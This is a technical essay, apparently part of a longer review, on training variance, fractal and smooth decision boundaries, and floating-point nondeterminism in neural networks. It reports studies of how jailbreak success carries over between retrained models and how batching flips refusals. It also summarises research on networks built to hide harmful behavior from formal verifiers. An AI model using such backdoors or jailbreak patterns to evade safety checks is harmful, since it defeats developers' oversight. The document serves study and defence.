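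Some of BERT's 27% churn may come from runs that learned the task badly. The task has only two possible answers, so one of the networks must be wrong whenever they disagree, and this churn implies an average error rate of at least 13.5%.

The size of the churn matters as much as the exponent, since churn that stays flat at 0.1% would concern few people. Ly and Gong found churn of about 0.1% for BERT when they cut the learning rate from 5 × 10^(−5) to 10^(−7), and about 0.4% for VGG-12 with correct labels when they cut it from 0.1 to 0.001. In most of their configurations, though not VGG-12 with correct labels, a learning rate low enough to make training reproducible also made the network perform worse. They suggest removing symmetries from the network as another remedy, since riddling depends on them, but the effect on the basins is still unknown.

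### Other accounts of the variation

Some of the evidence on when training is sensitive to small changes doesn't fit riddling well. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network for a while, copied it, perturbed the copy and trained both with all other randomness removed. They then checked whether the loss rises along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If it doesn't, the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss. Perturbing a single weight early in training reliably sent the copy to another valley, but the same perturbation later did not. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones, although longer pretraining made some language models less stable. The distance between the two networks also didn't grow exponentially, unlike in the simplest picture of chaos.

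If small perturbations of a half-trained network all lead to the same valley, its basin does not look riddled, at least at the scales tested. Ly and Gong explain the fading sensitivity by proposing that the holes take up a smaller share of the neighborhood as training approaches an attractor, but never disappear. A result from Summers and Dinneen is consistent with this. They trained for 500 passes through the data and found almost as much variation when they switched on the randomness only after the first 50. But their randomness continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues applied a single perturbation. The studies also define outcomes differently, which matters because two networks can lose different neurons and still lie in the same valley. I would expect a direct test to use one definition of outcome and repeat the exponent measurement at several stages of training.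 Neither group reports such a test.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, asks whether the variation between runs matters. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. The best had more than 95% accuracy, compared with an average of 94.42%, but their advantage didn't carry over to new images. The quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half.

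This is because the networks' errors on different images are almost independent. One image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks and another by 60.7%. If these results were independent, 22.0% of the networks would get both right, and 21.8% did. The errors therefore average out over many images, and Jordan estimates that true accuracy varies between runs by only about 0.03 percentage points. A retrained classifier is about as accurate overall as the old one, but whether it classifies a difficult image correctly is largely a matter of chance.

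This is compatible with riddling, which is about what model a run produces, not how good it is. However, Jordan found that overall accuracy did vary from run to run when training was unstable or when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. Attempts to make a language model misbehave probably fall into the second case.

### Safety after retraining

A test result or a certificate applies to one set of weights, so it still holds after retraining only if the weights come out exactly the same. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats reproducing the weights as largely an engineering problem. With fixed seeds and deterministic settings, a developer can repeat training exactly on one platform and software version, though usually not on a different type of GPU. Riddling doesn't prevent this, because identical starting conditions still lead to the same weights. But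 developers mostly retrain to change something, such as the data, and any such change is much larger than one bit.

The best measurement of what happens to safety behavior comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The team started with 75 language models, each with a billion weights, that had been pretrained on 25 different data sets with three random seeds each. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The team then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in different orders, which gave 150 models. Each one answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The team correlated the rates at which pairs of models failed to refuse each prompt, correcting for the noise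 from having only 20 answers.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Prompts that reliably break one and also the other | Same best attack template |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | not reported |

A prompt counts as reliable if it works at least nine times in ten, and an attack template is standard text that can go around any harmful request. Two models trained on the same data were hardly more alike than two trained on different data, so which jailbreaks work depends mostly on the particular pretraining run.

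Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, with bit-identical initial weights and the same data order. The repeats ran on the same type of hardware and differed only in small inconsistencies of GPU arithmetic. The resulting models correlated at 0.851, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that data set than to the 0.985 for a shared run. This is the closest result to Ly and Gong's for a language model's safety behavior, but it can't yield an exponent because the perturbation had a single, uncontrolled size.

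Models with a correlation of 0.81 still have a lot in common. The tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run on the same data only about 7% less often. The models are small by current standards, and the automatic judge missed many refusals, putting the average failure rate at 52.8%, which an audit lowered to 27.8%. When two of the researchers labeled answers from four models by hand, the gap between shared and separate runs was 0.156, smaller than the 0.203 from the judge's labels but still clear.

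Overall rates of unsafe behavior vary too. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models on harmless data with five seeds and then gave them 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, though some of the difference came from random sampling of the answers. Fine-tuning consistently made the models less safe, but by varying amounts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports smaller differences between two seeds for the safety training of Qwen3-8B, at most 2.3 percentage points in unsafe answers and 8.0 points in refusals of harmless requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that even without retraining or random sampling, 5 to 12% of decisions to refuse changed between repeated tests of the same weights, partly because the judge was inconsistent.

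How much a developer must retest after retraining a model depends on the claim. Average accuracy on ordinary inputs needs only a quick check if training is stable. A certificate for a particular input has to be recomputed because the old calculation used the old weights. Known jailbreaks are worth trying first, since most of the reliable ones will still work on the new model. Passing that test is weak evidence of safety, though, because the best attack on the new model is usually a different one, and finding it takes a new search. Repeating only the safety training on the same pretrained model preserves much more, but a quarter of the reliable jailbreaks still fall below a nine-in-ten success rate, and others may rise above it.

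Comparing two training methods takes several runs of each. Chang and colleagues found that ranking two data sets by training one model on each gave the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons. A guarantee about the training procedure would take far more runs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs produce a model that fails on a given input, a developer would have to train 59 models and see none of them fail.

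## Decision regions in a single pass through a network

After training, a network's weights stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary function that passes an input through its layers once and returns an answer. The fractal boundaries described so far all came from repeating a rule many times, as in Newton's method or gradient descent. A single pass has only as many steps as the network has layers. For the usual types of network, this is enough to prove that the boundary between two answers is not fractal. The proof doesn't show how far one has to zoom in before the boundary looks simple, though, and it can be very far.

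### Flat pieces and smooth surfaces

A classifier computes a score for each possible answer and gives the answer with the highest score. The boundary between two answers therefore lies where the difference F(x) between their scores is zero.

In a network of ReLU units, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant (the bias). It outputs the sum if that is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). As long as no unit switches, the network only takes weighted sums of weighted sums, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a convex region with flat sides. N units have at most 2^N patterns, so the network has at most 2^N linear regions, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) point out in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*.

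Inside one linear region, the solutions of F(x) = 0, if any, form part of a flat sheet with one dimension fewer than the input space. The whole boundary therefore consists of finitely many flat pieces. Its dimension is n − 1 and its uncertainty exponent is 1, as for a single straight border. If two scores tie throughout a region, a fixed tie-breaking rule moves the boundary to the sides of that region, which are also flat. The same argument holds for networks with convolutions, max pooling and skip connections, because chaining piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also uses this fact.

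Many networks, including most language models, instead use curved functions such as tanh, GELU or the softmax in attention layers. These functions are analytic: near every point, they equal a convergent power series. Sums, products and chains of analytic functions are also analytic, as are quotients whose denominator is never zero, so F is analytic too. Wherever the gradient of F is not zero, the boundary is a smooth surface. Where the gradient is zero, sheets of the boundary can cross, as the two lines that solve xy = 0 do at the origin. Unless F is zero everywhere, the solutions of F = 0 within any closed and bounded part of the input space form finitely many smooth pieces of dimension n − 1 or less, by a classical theorem on analytic functions. The exponent is therefore again 1.

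The zero set of an infinitely differentiable function can still be fractal, since any closed set, including the Koch curve, is the zero set of some such function. Apart from the exceptional points, the boundaries of a network with sigmoid units can't have fractal properties because the sigmoid is also analytic. The blog post *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* argues that they can't because the sigmoid is differentiable, but differentiability alone is not enough.

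The proof needs a finite number of units, a fixed number of layers, units that are piecewise linear or analytic, and exact arithmetic. Without the first condition, true fractals can appear. Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025), in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*, study networks with random weights in the limit of infinitely wide layers. Their inputs lie on a sphere of dimension d, and the boundary is the set where the output equals a fixed threshold. If each unit jumps from 0 to 1 at its own threshold, the boundary of a network with L hidden layers has, with positive probability, a fractal dimension of

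d − β^L.

For this step function β is 1/2, so the uncertainty exponent, β^L, is 0.5 with one hidden layer and 0.125 with three. A finite network of the same units has a boundary made only of flat pieces, so the boundary of a very wide one can look fractal down to some small scale but not below it.

With ReLU or tanh units, the boundaries of these infinitely wide random networks are ordinary surfaces. Di Lillo and colleagues say that the boundaries of the ReLU networks become fractal after "lazy" training, in which each weight barely changes, but they leave the details to later work.

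### A finite network that looks fractal

A very small network shows how misleading a finite range of scales can be. It has one input x, and every layer applies the same function:

T(x) = 3x − 3·ReLU(2x − 1).

Each layer needs one ReLU unit and a direct connection that carries 3x past it. The unit is off below x = 1/2, where T(x) = 3x, and on above 1/2, where T(x) = 3 − 3x. The graph is a tent that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose an input is safe if the final output is at least 0.

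With one layer, the safe inputs are those from 0 to 1. Any other input gives a negative number, which every further layer triples, so adding layers never makes that input safe. With two layers, the safe inputs are those from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1, because the first layer turns only these into numbers from 0 to 1. The first layer sends the middle third above 1, and the second layer then sends it below 0.

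Each additional layer removes the middle third of every remaining interval. Repeating this forever gives the Cantor set, one of the oldest known fractals. After 11 layers, the safe set consists of 1,024 intervals, each of length 3^(−10), or about 0.000017. Together they cover 1.7% of the line from 0 to 1, and the boundary consists of their 2,048 end points.

The table gives the share of inputs between 0 and 1 that lie within ε of the boundary, calculated from the lengths of the intervals and gaps.

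| ε | 11 layers | Unlimited layers (Cantor set) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 43.6% | 43.6% |
| 10^(−3) | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 10^(−4) | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| 10^(−5) | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 10^(−6) | 0.41% | 1.6% |
| 10^(−7) | 0.041% | 0.67% |

The two columns are the same down to ε = 10^(−5). Covering the Cantor set with boxes one third the size takes twice as many boxes, so its dimension is log 2 / log 3, about 0.63, and α is about 0.37. Making ε ten times smaller therefore cuts the uncertain share by a factor of only about 2.3. Once ε is well below the length of an interval, the 11-layer network has no finer detail left, so its uncertain share is 4,094ε and falls in proportion to ε.

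The network looks fractal over a range of scales spanning a factor of 3^10, or almost five powers of ten. That is slightly wider than the range measured for Newton's method, and far wider than is usual for fractals reported in physics. Box counting over this range could not distinguish the network from a true fractal. Each further layer extends the range by a factor of three. With 100 layers, the detail would continue down to about 10^(−47), much finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can resolve near most inputs.

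Even when ε is smaller than the finest detail in the boundary, the uncertain share is about 2,000 times that of a network with a single threshold in the middle of the line, whose uncertain share is 2ε.

### How many pieces depth allows

The number of linear regions limits how complicated a boundary can be. Along a line through the input space, the score difference F can cross zero at most once in each region, unless it is zero throughout. In the 11-layer network, F has 2,048 linear pieces and crosses zero once in each. A network with 11 ReLU units can have at most 2^11 = 2,048 linear regions, so none can produce more crossings.

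Montúfar and colleagues explain such numbers by folding. A layer can map several parts of its input space onto the same outputs, as T does with the left and right thirds of the line. Any boundary the later layers create then appears in each of those parts. In their construction, a layer with n units and n₀ inputs folds each input coordinate into n/n₀ strips, making (n/n₀)^(n₀) cells that the layer maps onto the same outputs.

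In a network with two inputs and four layers of eight units, each of the first three layers can fold 16 cells of its input onto one another, so any pattern the last layer produces appears 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 times. The last layer's eight units can divide a plane into 37 regions, so the whole network can produce 4,096 × 37 = 151,552 regions. A single layer of 32 units could produce at most 529.

Well-chosen weights can reach these numbers. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied how many regions networks usually have in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. They proved that with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units, whatever the depth. They then trained networks on MNIST digits to 95–98% accuracy and counted the regions along lines through the input space. The count started very close to the number of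 units, fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but always stayed within a small factor of its starting value. By this rule, a typical network of 11 units would have about 11 regions along a line, compared with 2,048 for the repeated map T.

A unit adds many regions only if it switches on and off many times along the line, which requires its weighted sum to repeatedly cross the value at which the unit switches. When slopes are moderate and biases are not all bunched together, a unit typically switches only a few times, however many layers come before it.

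Recognizing digits may be too easy to need many regions. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, also from 2019, Hanin and Rolnick gave networks a task for which extra regions would be useful. They trained a network of three 32-unit layers to memorize random labels for random points in a plane. Their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training. Training increased the number by only a small constant factor, though the increase was larger when there was more to memorize. When the task became too hard, the network failed to learn it and did not develop the extra regions it needed.

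The theorem in this second paper limits the average number of regions per unit of volume, and this limit also doesn't grow exponentially with depth. The theorem assumes moderate slopes and spread-out biases, but training is not guaranteed to preserve either. It also excludes networks that reuse weights, such as convolutional networks, although Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for them. The evidence that training keeps the number of regions low therefore comes from experiments with small networks.

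Montúfar and colleagues point out that linear regions always survive small enough changes to the weights, because each region has some volume. Larger changes can remove most of a network's folds, and this fragility might make highly folded networks rare. Hanin and Rolnick show the effect on a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth that Matus Telgarsky built from 3n + 4 units. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases destroys most of the teeth.

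Each of the four numbers in the formula for the map T can be changed by up to 4%, independently in every layer, and all 1,024 safe intervals remain, slightly moved. They survive because the tent's peak of 1.5 is well above the 1 it needs to exceed. So boundaries with this much detail can occupy a region of weight space with nonzero volume. They seem to be uncommon because random weights rarely land in such a region and ordinary training doesn't lead there, but someone could deliberately choose weights inside one.

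### Random networks in the chaotic phase

Counting linear regions doesn't work for curved units such as tanh, and it says little about how far a small change in the input spreads. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, treated the layers of a wide random network as steps in time and followed two nearby inputs from one layer to the next. The weights have variance σ_w² divided by the number of units in the layer before. The average growth of a small difference in one layer is

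χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q · z)²],

where φ′ is the slope of the unit's function, q is the value at which the typical squared size of a unit's input settles after a few layers, z is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and E stands for the average over z. This χ describes squared distances, so distances themselves grow by about √χ per layer.

Poole and colleagues call a network ordered if χ is below 1, where nearby inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and chaotic if χ is above 1, where they move apart. Large weights tend to make a network chaotic, while large biases, which are the same for every input, tend to make it ordered. The logarithm of χ plays the role of a Lyapunov exponent, but the chaos is only transient because the signal stops at the last layer.

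Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. In the chaotic phase, the circle became more and more tangled, and a measure of its total curvature grew exponentially with depth but not with width. Working backwards, the calculation shows that a flat boundary at the last layer corresponds to a curved one among the inputs, whose principal curvatures (the amounts by which it bends in different directions) grow exponentially with the number of layers in between.

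Curvature that grows exponentially with depth is still finite after a fixed number of layers, so the boundary looks flat at a small enough scale. χ gives a rough estimate of that scale. With χ = 2 and 20 layers, small distances grow by a factor of about 1,000, so the boundary can have fine structure over about three powers of ten in scale.

Di Lillo and colleagues reach a matching result for the size of the boundary. In infinitely wide networks with ReLU or tanh units, the boundary's expected area is proportional to χ^(L/2), so it shrinks with depth in ordered networks and grows exponentially in chaotic ones. For ReLU networks with the standard initial weights and no biases, χ is exactly 1, so the expected area doesn't depend on depth, just as the region counts didn't. Di Lillo and colleagues suggest that signals pass well through deep networks in this balanced case, whereas ordered networks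 lose information after a few layers and strongly chaotic ones scramble it. If so, the initial weights that make deep networks trainable also keep their boundaries fairly simple at the start of training.

All of this describes networks before training. Training could in principle move a network far into the chaotic phase, so the boundaries of trained networks must be measured separately.

### What trained image classifiers show

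In an early study, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for paths between images that a classifier put in the same class. They could join the images without leaving the class, which suggests that a decision region is one connected piece. They also found that near ordinary images the boundary was flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. A connected region can still have a very rough edge, though. Separate intervals along one line, like those of the map T, may also join up through other dimensions.

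The most detailed measurements come from Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They studied standard and adversarially trained versions of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, all trained on CIFAR-10. The training data for the adversarially trained versions included images altered to fool the network. They chose 100 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly.

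For each image, an optimizer searched for the smallest change that altered the network's answer. It then repeated the search, each time at right angles to all the changes already found, for up to 50 directions. The team also picked 100 random directions within the space spanned by these 50 (and by smaller sets of them) and located the boundary along each by repeatedly halving an interval. The table shows how often two ResNet-50 networks were still correct after a change of a given length. Direction 1 has the nearest boundary, and direction 10 is the tenth the optimizer found.

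| Length of the change | Standard, direction 1 | Standard, direction 10 | Adversarially trained, direction 1 | Adversarially trained, direction 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over all of them, shifts each number by about one brightness level out of 256. The boundary of the standard network is therefore very close to ordinary images in many directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and steadily as Paiton and colleagues added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. In random directions between the ones the optimizer had found, the boundary was usually at a similar distance, though sometimes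 much farther away. They conclude that the boundary comes close to an image over a large continuous area rather than in isolated spikes.

They measured curvature for 50 of the images. A ReLU network has no curvature except at its kinks, so they trained versions of ResNet-50 with ELUs, which are curved for negative inputs. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent toward the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more in the directions where it was closest to the image than in random directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it farther from the image, and this training had a much larger effect than the choice of architecture.

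In the paper, "smoothly" describes how the distance changes as the number of directions grows, and doesn't imply that the surface lacks fine detail. In a space of 50 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so 100 of them sample the space very sparsely. A search by halving finds one place along a line where the answer changes, but can miss a thin sliver of another class closer to the image. The team also left out boundary points with impossible pixel values, which removed up to 60% of the sampled directions for some of the standard network's measurements. The results are good evidence against a boundary that is jagged at the scale of the distances in the table, but weaker evidence about structure a thousand times smaller.

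Attempts to measure a fractal dimension directly have not filled this gap. *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (Alexiev, 2020) estimated a dimension for the class boundaries of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Alexiev developed the method for a competition on predicting how well networks do on new data. He counted pairs of images with different labels within a distance r of each other and measured how the count grew with r. To explore the space between real images, he also blended pairs of them and used the network's own answers as labels for the blends. The method did not compete with the best entries, and he suspected that its estimates varied too much.

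Alexiev reports no values for the dimension itself. Any such values would be hard to interpret, because his smallest distances were those between the closest images in a random batch of about a hundred, and the changes that fool a standard classifier are typically far smaller.

*eDCF* (2025) does give a boundary dimension, but for simpler classifiers than neural networks. A decision tree, which splits data by a series of yes-or-no questions, learned to recognize the Sierpinski carpet, a fractal made of a square with ever smaller square holes. The tree's boundary had a dimension of only 1.02, close to an ordinary curve's dimension of 1. So a classifier trained on fractal data doesn't necessarily have a fractal boundary.

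Where researchers have looked, trained networks are far less rough than their architecture permits. The number of linear regions along a line stays close to the number of units, although it could grow exponentially with depth, and the decision boundaries of image classifiers change gradually from one direction to another. But a modern image classifier has millions of units, counting each position in the image separately. If the region count still matched the number of units, as it does in small networks, a line between two images could cross millions of kinks, though the classifier's answer would change at very few of them.

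A direct test would count pairs of nearby inputs that get different answers, as in the measurement for Newton's method. A slope of 1 throughout would mean that the boundary is simple at every scale tested. A shallower slope that rose to 1 at smaller distances would show where the fine structure ends. None of these studies ran this test on a trained network. Tests at very small distances would also have to account for rounding, because the proof that boundaries are flat or smooth assumes exact arithmetic.

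## Where rounding error decides the answer

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. The program it runs therefore only approximates the function whose boundaries are provably flat or smooth. The difference rarely matters, but when two answers are almost tied, rounding can decide between them.

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets its scale, as in scientific notation. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighboring numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. With so few digits, the order of additions can change a sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.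 Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

### The same prompt in a different batch

Each layer of a language model adds up thousands of products. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU computes these sums. If the batch is small, the GPU may split each sum among several of its processing units to compute the parts in parallel, while in a large batch each unit can add up whole sums by itself. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

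*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave identical results every time, but using a different batch size changed them. It argues against the common explanation that a model's outputs vary for the same input because the timing of parallel processors is unpredictable.

The company then tested the effect on text with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. It gave Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

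Hardware and batch size can also change a model's answers. Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, was affected most. On 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across setups was 9 percentage points in BF16, or about three problems, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their text between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic.

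### Speckle at a constructed tie

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied what rounding does to very small changes in a prompt's embeddings. They used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, which have about 8 and 20 billion weights, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic. Their function f takes an embedding x and returns the vector from which the model's last step computes a score for each possible next token. For a direction v of length 1, they measured

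‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε,

which is how far the output moves per unit of movement in the input. The limit of this ratio as ε goes to zero is the directional condition number. In exact arithmetic, the ratio settles down as ε shrinks. On a computer it doesn't, and Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

- **Constant.** The smallest changes vanish in rounding, and the output stays the same to the last bit. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, this held for changes up to about 10^(−10) in each of 4,096 directions.
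- **Chaotic.** Slightly larger changes survive, but the rounding errors they set off outweigh the changes themselves. The output moves about equally far in every direction, although the exact function is much more sensitive in some directions than in others.
- **Signal-dominated.** With larger changes, such as ε = 0.1, the real differences in sensitivity reappear.

They also moved the embedding in tiny steps along a sensitive direction and divided each change in the output by the length of the step. The median of these ratios was exactly 0 for both models. Depending on the set of prompts, the mean was 263,000 or 676,000 for GPT-OSS-20B and 3.8 million or 8.8 million for Llama-3.1-8B.

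The median and mean are so far apart because the output stays constant over most steps and occasionally jumps. An embedding in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. A shift of 10^(−10), spread evenly over the list, changes each number by about 1.6 × 10^(−12), while neighboring 32-bit numbers near 0.01 are about 10^(−9) apart. Nearly every number therefore rounds back to its old value, and most steps change nothing. Occasionally a number rounds to the next value instead, which changes the rounding in many later operations and makes the output jump. For example, if each step has length 10^(−13) and one step in 1,000 changes the output by 0.0001 while the rest change nothing, the ratio is a billion for that step and 0 for the others, so the median is 0 and the mean is a million.

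These means reflect rounding rather than the sensitivity of the exact function. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the exact function's ratio is at most about 615 in any direction, but a single measurement in 32-bit arithmetic gave more than 900. When Islam and colleagues averaged 100 measurements with tiny random shifts added to the input, the result was near 600.

The experiment closest to the subject of fractal boundaries shifted this prompt's embedding until the two leading tokens had almost equal scores. It then mapped which token won across small planes around that point, extending 10^(−8) in each direction with a grid spacing of 10^(−10). Across the three planes tested, 15.4% to 16.3% of pairs of adjacent grid cells had different winners, and the map broke up into 779 to 866 separate regions. One plane included the direction in which the exact function is least sensitive, and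 it was almost as fragmented as the others.

Islam and colleagues call this geometry fractal, but they mapped it at only one scale and measured no dimension. The speckle also can't continue to ever smaller scales, because the computer can represent only finitely many points. Even in the most sensitive direction, a shift of 10^(−8) changes the exact output by only about 0.000006. In the step-by-step measurements, rounding moved the output by about 0.0001 or more. The exact output therefore varies across the whole plane by less than the rounding error, and a map in 64-bit arithmetic should show at most one nearly straight border.

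The planes are also far smaller than the distance between real tokens. Two embeddings whose entries differ by about 0.01 each are 0.64 apart, or about 32 million times the width of a plane. For ordinary prompts, the margin (the difference between the top two scores) averaged between 0.5 and 1 and barely changed during the tiny steps. Someone typing a slightly different prompt can reach this speckle, deliberately or by accident, only if the new prompt produces a near-tie.

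### Near-ties in long answers

A long answer gives a model hundreds or thousands of chances to reach a near-tie between candidate tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how large a margin rounding can overturn in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same text both alone and in batches of 32, and compared 32,640 next-token predictions.

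| Number format | Change in the margin that 99.9% of predictions stayed within | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.000055 | 0 |
| FP16 (16-bit, three more significant bits than BF16) | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.375 | 320 |

In another FP16 run, all 62 changed predictions were among the 4.3% with a margin below 0.05. Margins are usually much larger. For a version of the model fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, the median margin on a set of such problems was about 6.

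Larger models have similar rates. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in five models with up to 14 billion weights, counting only up to the first difference in each answer. Before that point, the models' stored internal states differed by a small amount that stayed steady from token to token. Rounding differences could therefore change a token whenever a near-tie occurred, without first building up over a long text, and from then on the model was continuing a different text.

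If each token independently has a 0.5% chance of changing, half of all answers will have changed by about the 140th token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed a similar rate on the school mathematics problems, where answers averaged 119 tokens and 53.8% of them changed with the batch size.

A model's wording can change without its decision changing. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching changes a model's refusals. Across 15 models, between 0% and 2.39% of safety results changed. More changed from compliance to refusal (159) than the reverse (81). But automatic scoring exaggerates such changes. In a related study of three small models, Kadadekar checked 63 apparent changes by hand and found only 17 were real, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

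If the same low rate applied to a service that handles a million borderline requests a day, about 1,600 of them would get a different decision. A developer who tests prompts one at a time can miss these cases. Testing in batches can miss them too, because the effect depends on the exact size of the computation. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that more than half of the margins changed with texts of 256 tokens, but none changed with texts of 512 tokens at the three batch sizes they tried.

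### The cost of repeatable answers

The most direct remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, a GPU routine that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers about Feynman were identical. Kadadekar reran 55 cases already suspected of being sensitive to batching. With standard kernels, 22 of the results changed, and with batch-invariant kernels, none did.

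Other methods keep the fast kernels. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt separately and then pads every batch to a fixed size, so the order of additions stays the same. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text the fast way and checks it against a repeatable computation. Chu and colleagues check only tokens with small margins. Yuan and colleagues instead propose LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32.

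| Method | Measured cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | More than twice the delay, up to 74% fewer tokens per second | Zhao and colleagues |
| Fixed batch size | 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels | Zhao and colleagues |
| 32-bit arithmetic throughout | Twice the memory and time of BF16 | Yuan and colleagues |
| LayerCast | 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic | Yuan and colleagues |
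| LayerCast, Llama-3.1-8B | 354% more time than BF16 | Chu and colleagues |
| Checking every token, Llama-3.1-8B | 65% more time than BF16 | Chu and colleagues |
| Checking small margins, Llama-3.1-8B | 29% more time than BF16 | Chu and colleagues |

Checking only small margins made every tested answer repeatable, but the threshold came from trial and error, so an answer with a margin above it could still change in rare cases. Fixing the batch size guarantees repeatable answers only while the hardware type, software version and number format stay the same. Higher precision works across different setups and makes near-ties rarer, but it doesn't eliminate them.

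Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to avoid this runtime overhead by training the model to produce wider margins. The share of answers that changed with batch size fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on the mathematics problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%.

Repeatable arithmetic doesn't remove the speckle either. It makes the same input give the same answer every time, but at a near-tie, an input that differs in the last digit may still give the other answer.

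### Proofs about the program that runs

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property, such as giving the same answer for every image close to a given one. Most verifiers prove this for the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, without rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents images constructed so that rounding error breaks a proven guarantee.

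In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved that a verifier can be correct about a network's exact function and still wrong about the deployed program. They also built networks that switch to harmful behavior only under a certain number format or order of additions. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behavior in at least one of these networks.

Those networks were designed to deceive, and an ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a switch by accident. An honest developer is more likely to face a proof with almost no margin. If the proof shows that the right answer's lead is larger than any change rounding could make to it, the proof also holds for the deployed program. The maximum effect of rounding is hard to find when the order of additions can vary, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is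 computationally intractable in general. If the order is fixed and known, a standard method that tracks upper and lower limits through the network can follow the same order and rounding rules, so its proof covers the deployed program. Deterministic kernels therefore help with verification as well as with repeatable tests.

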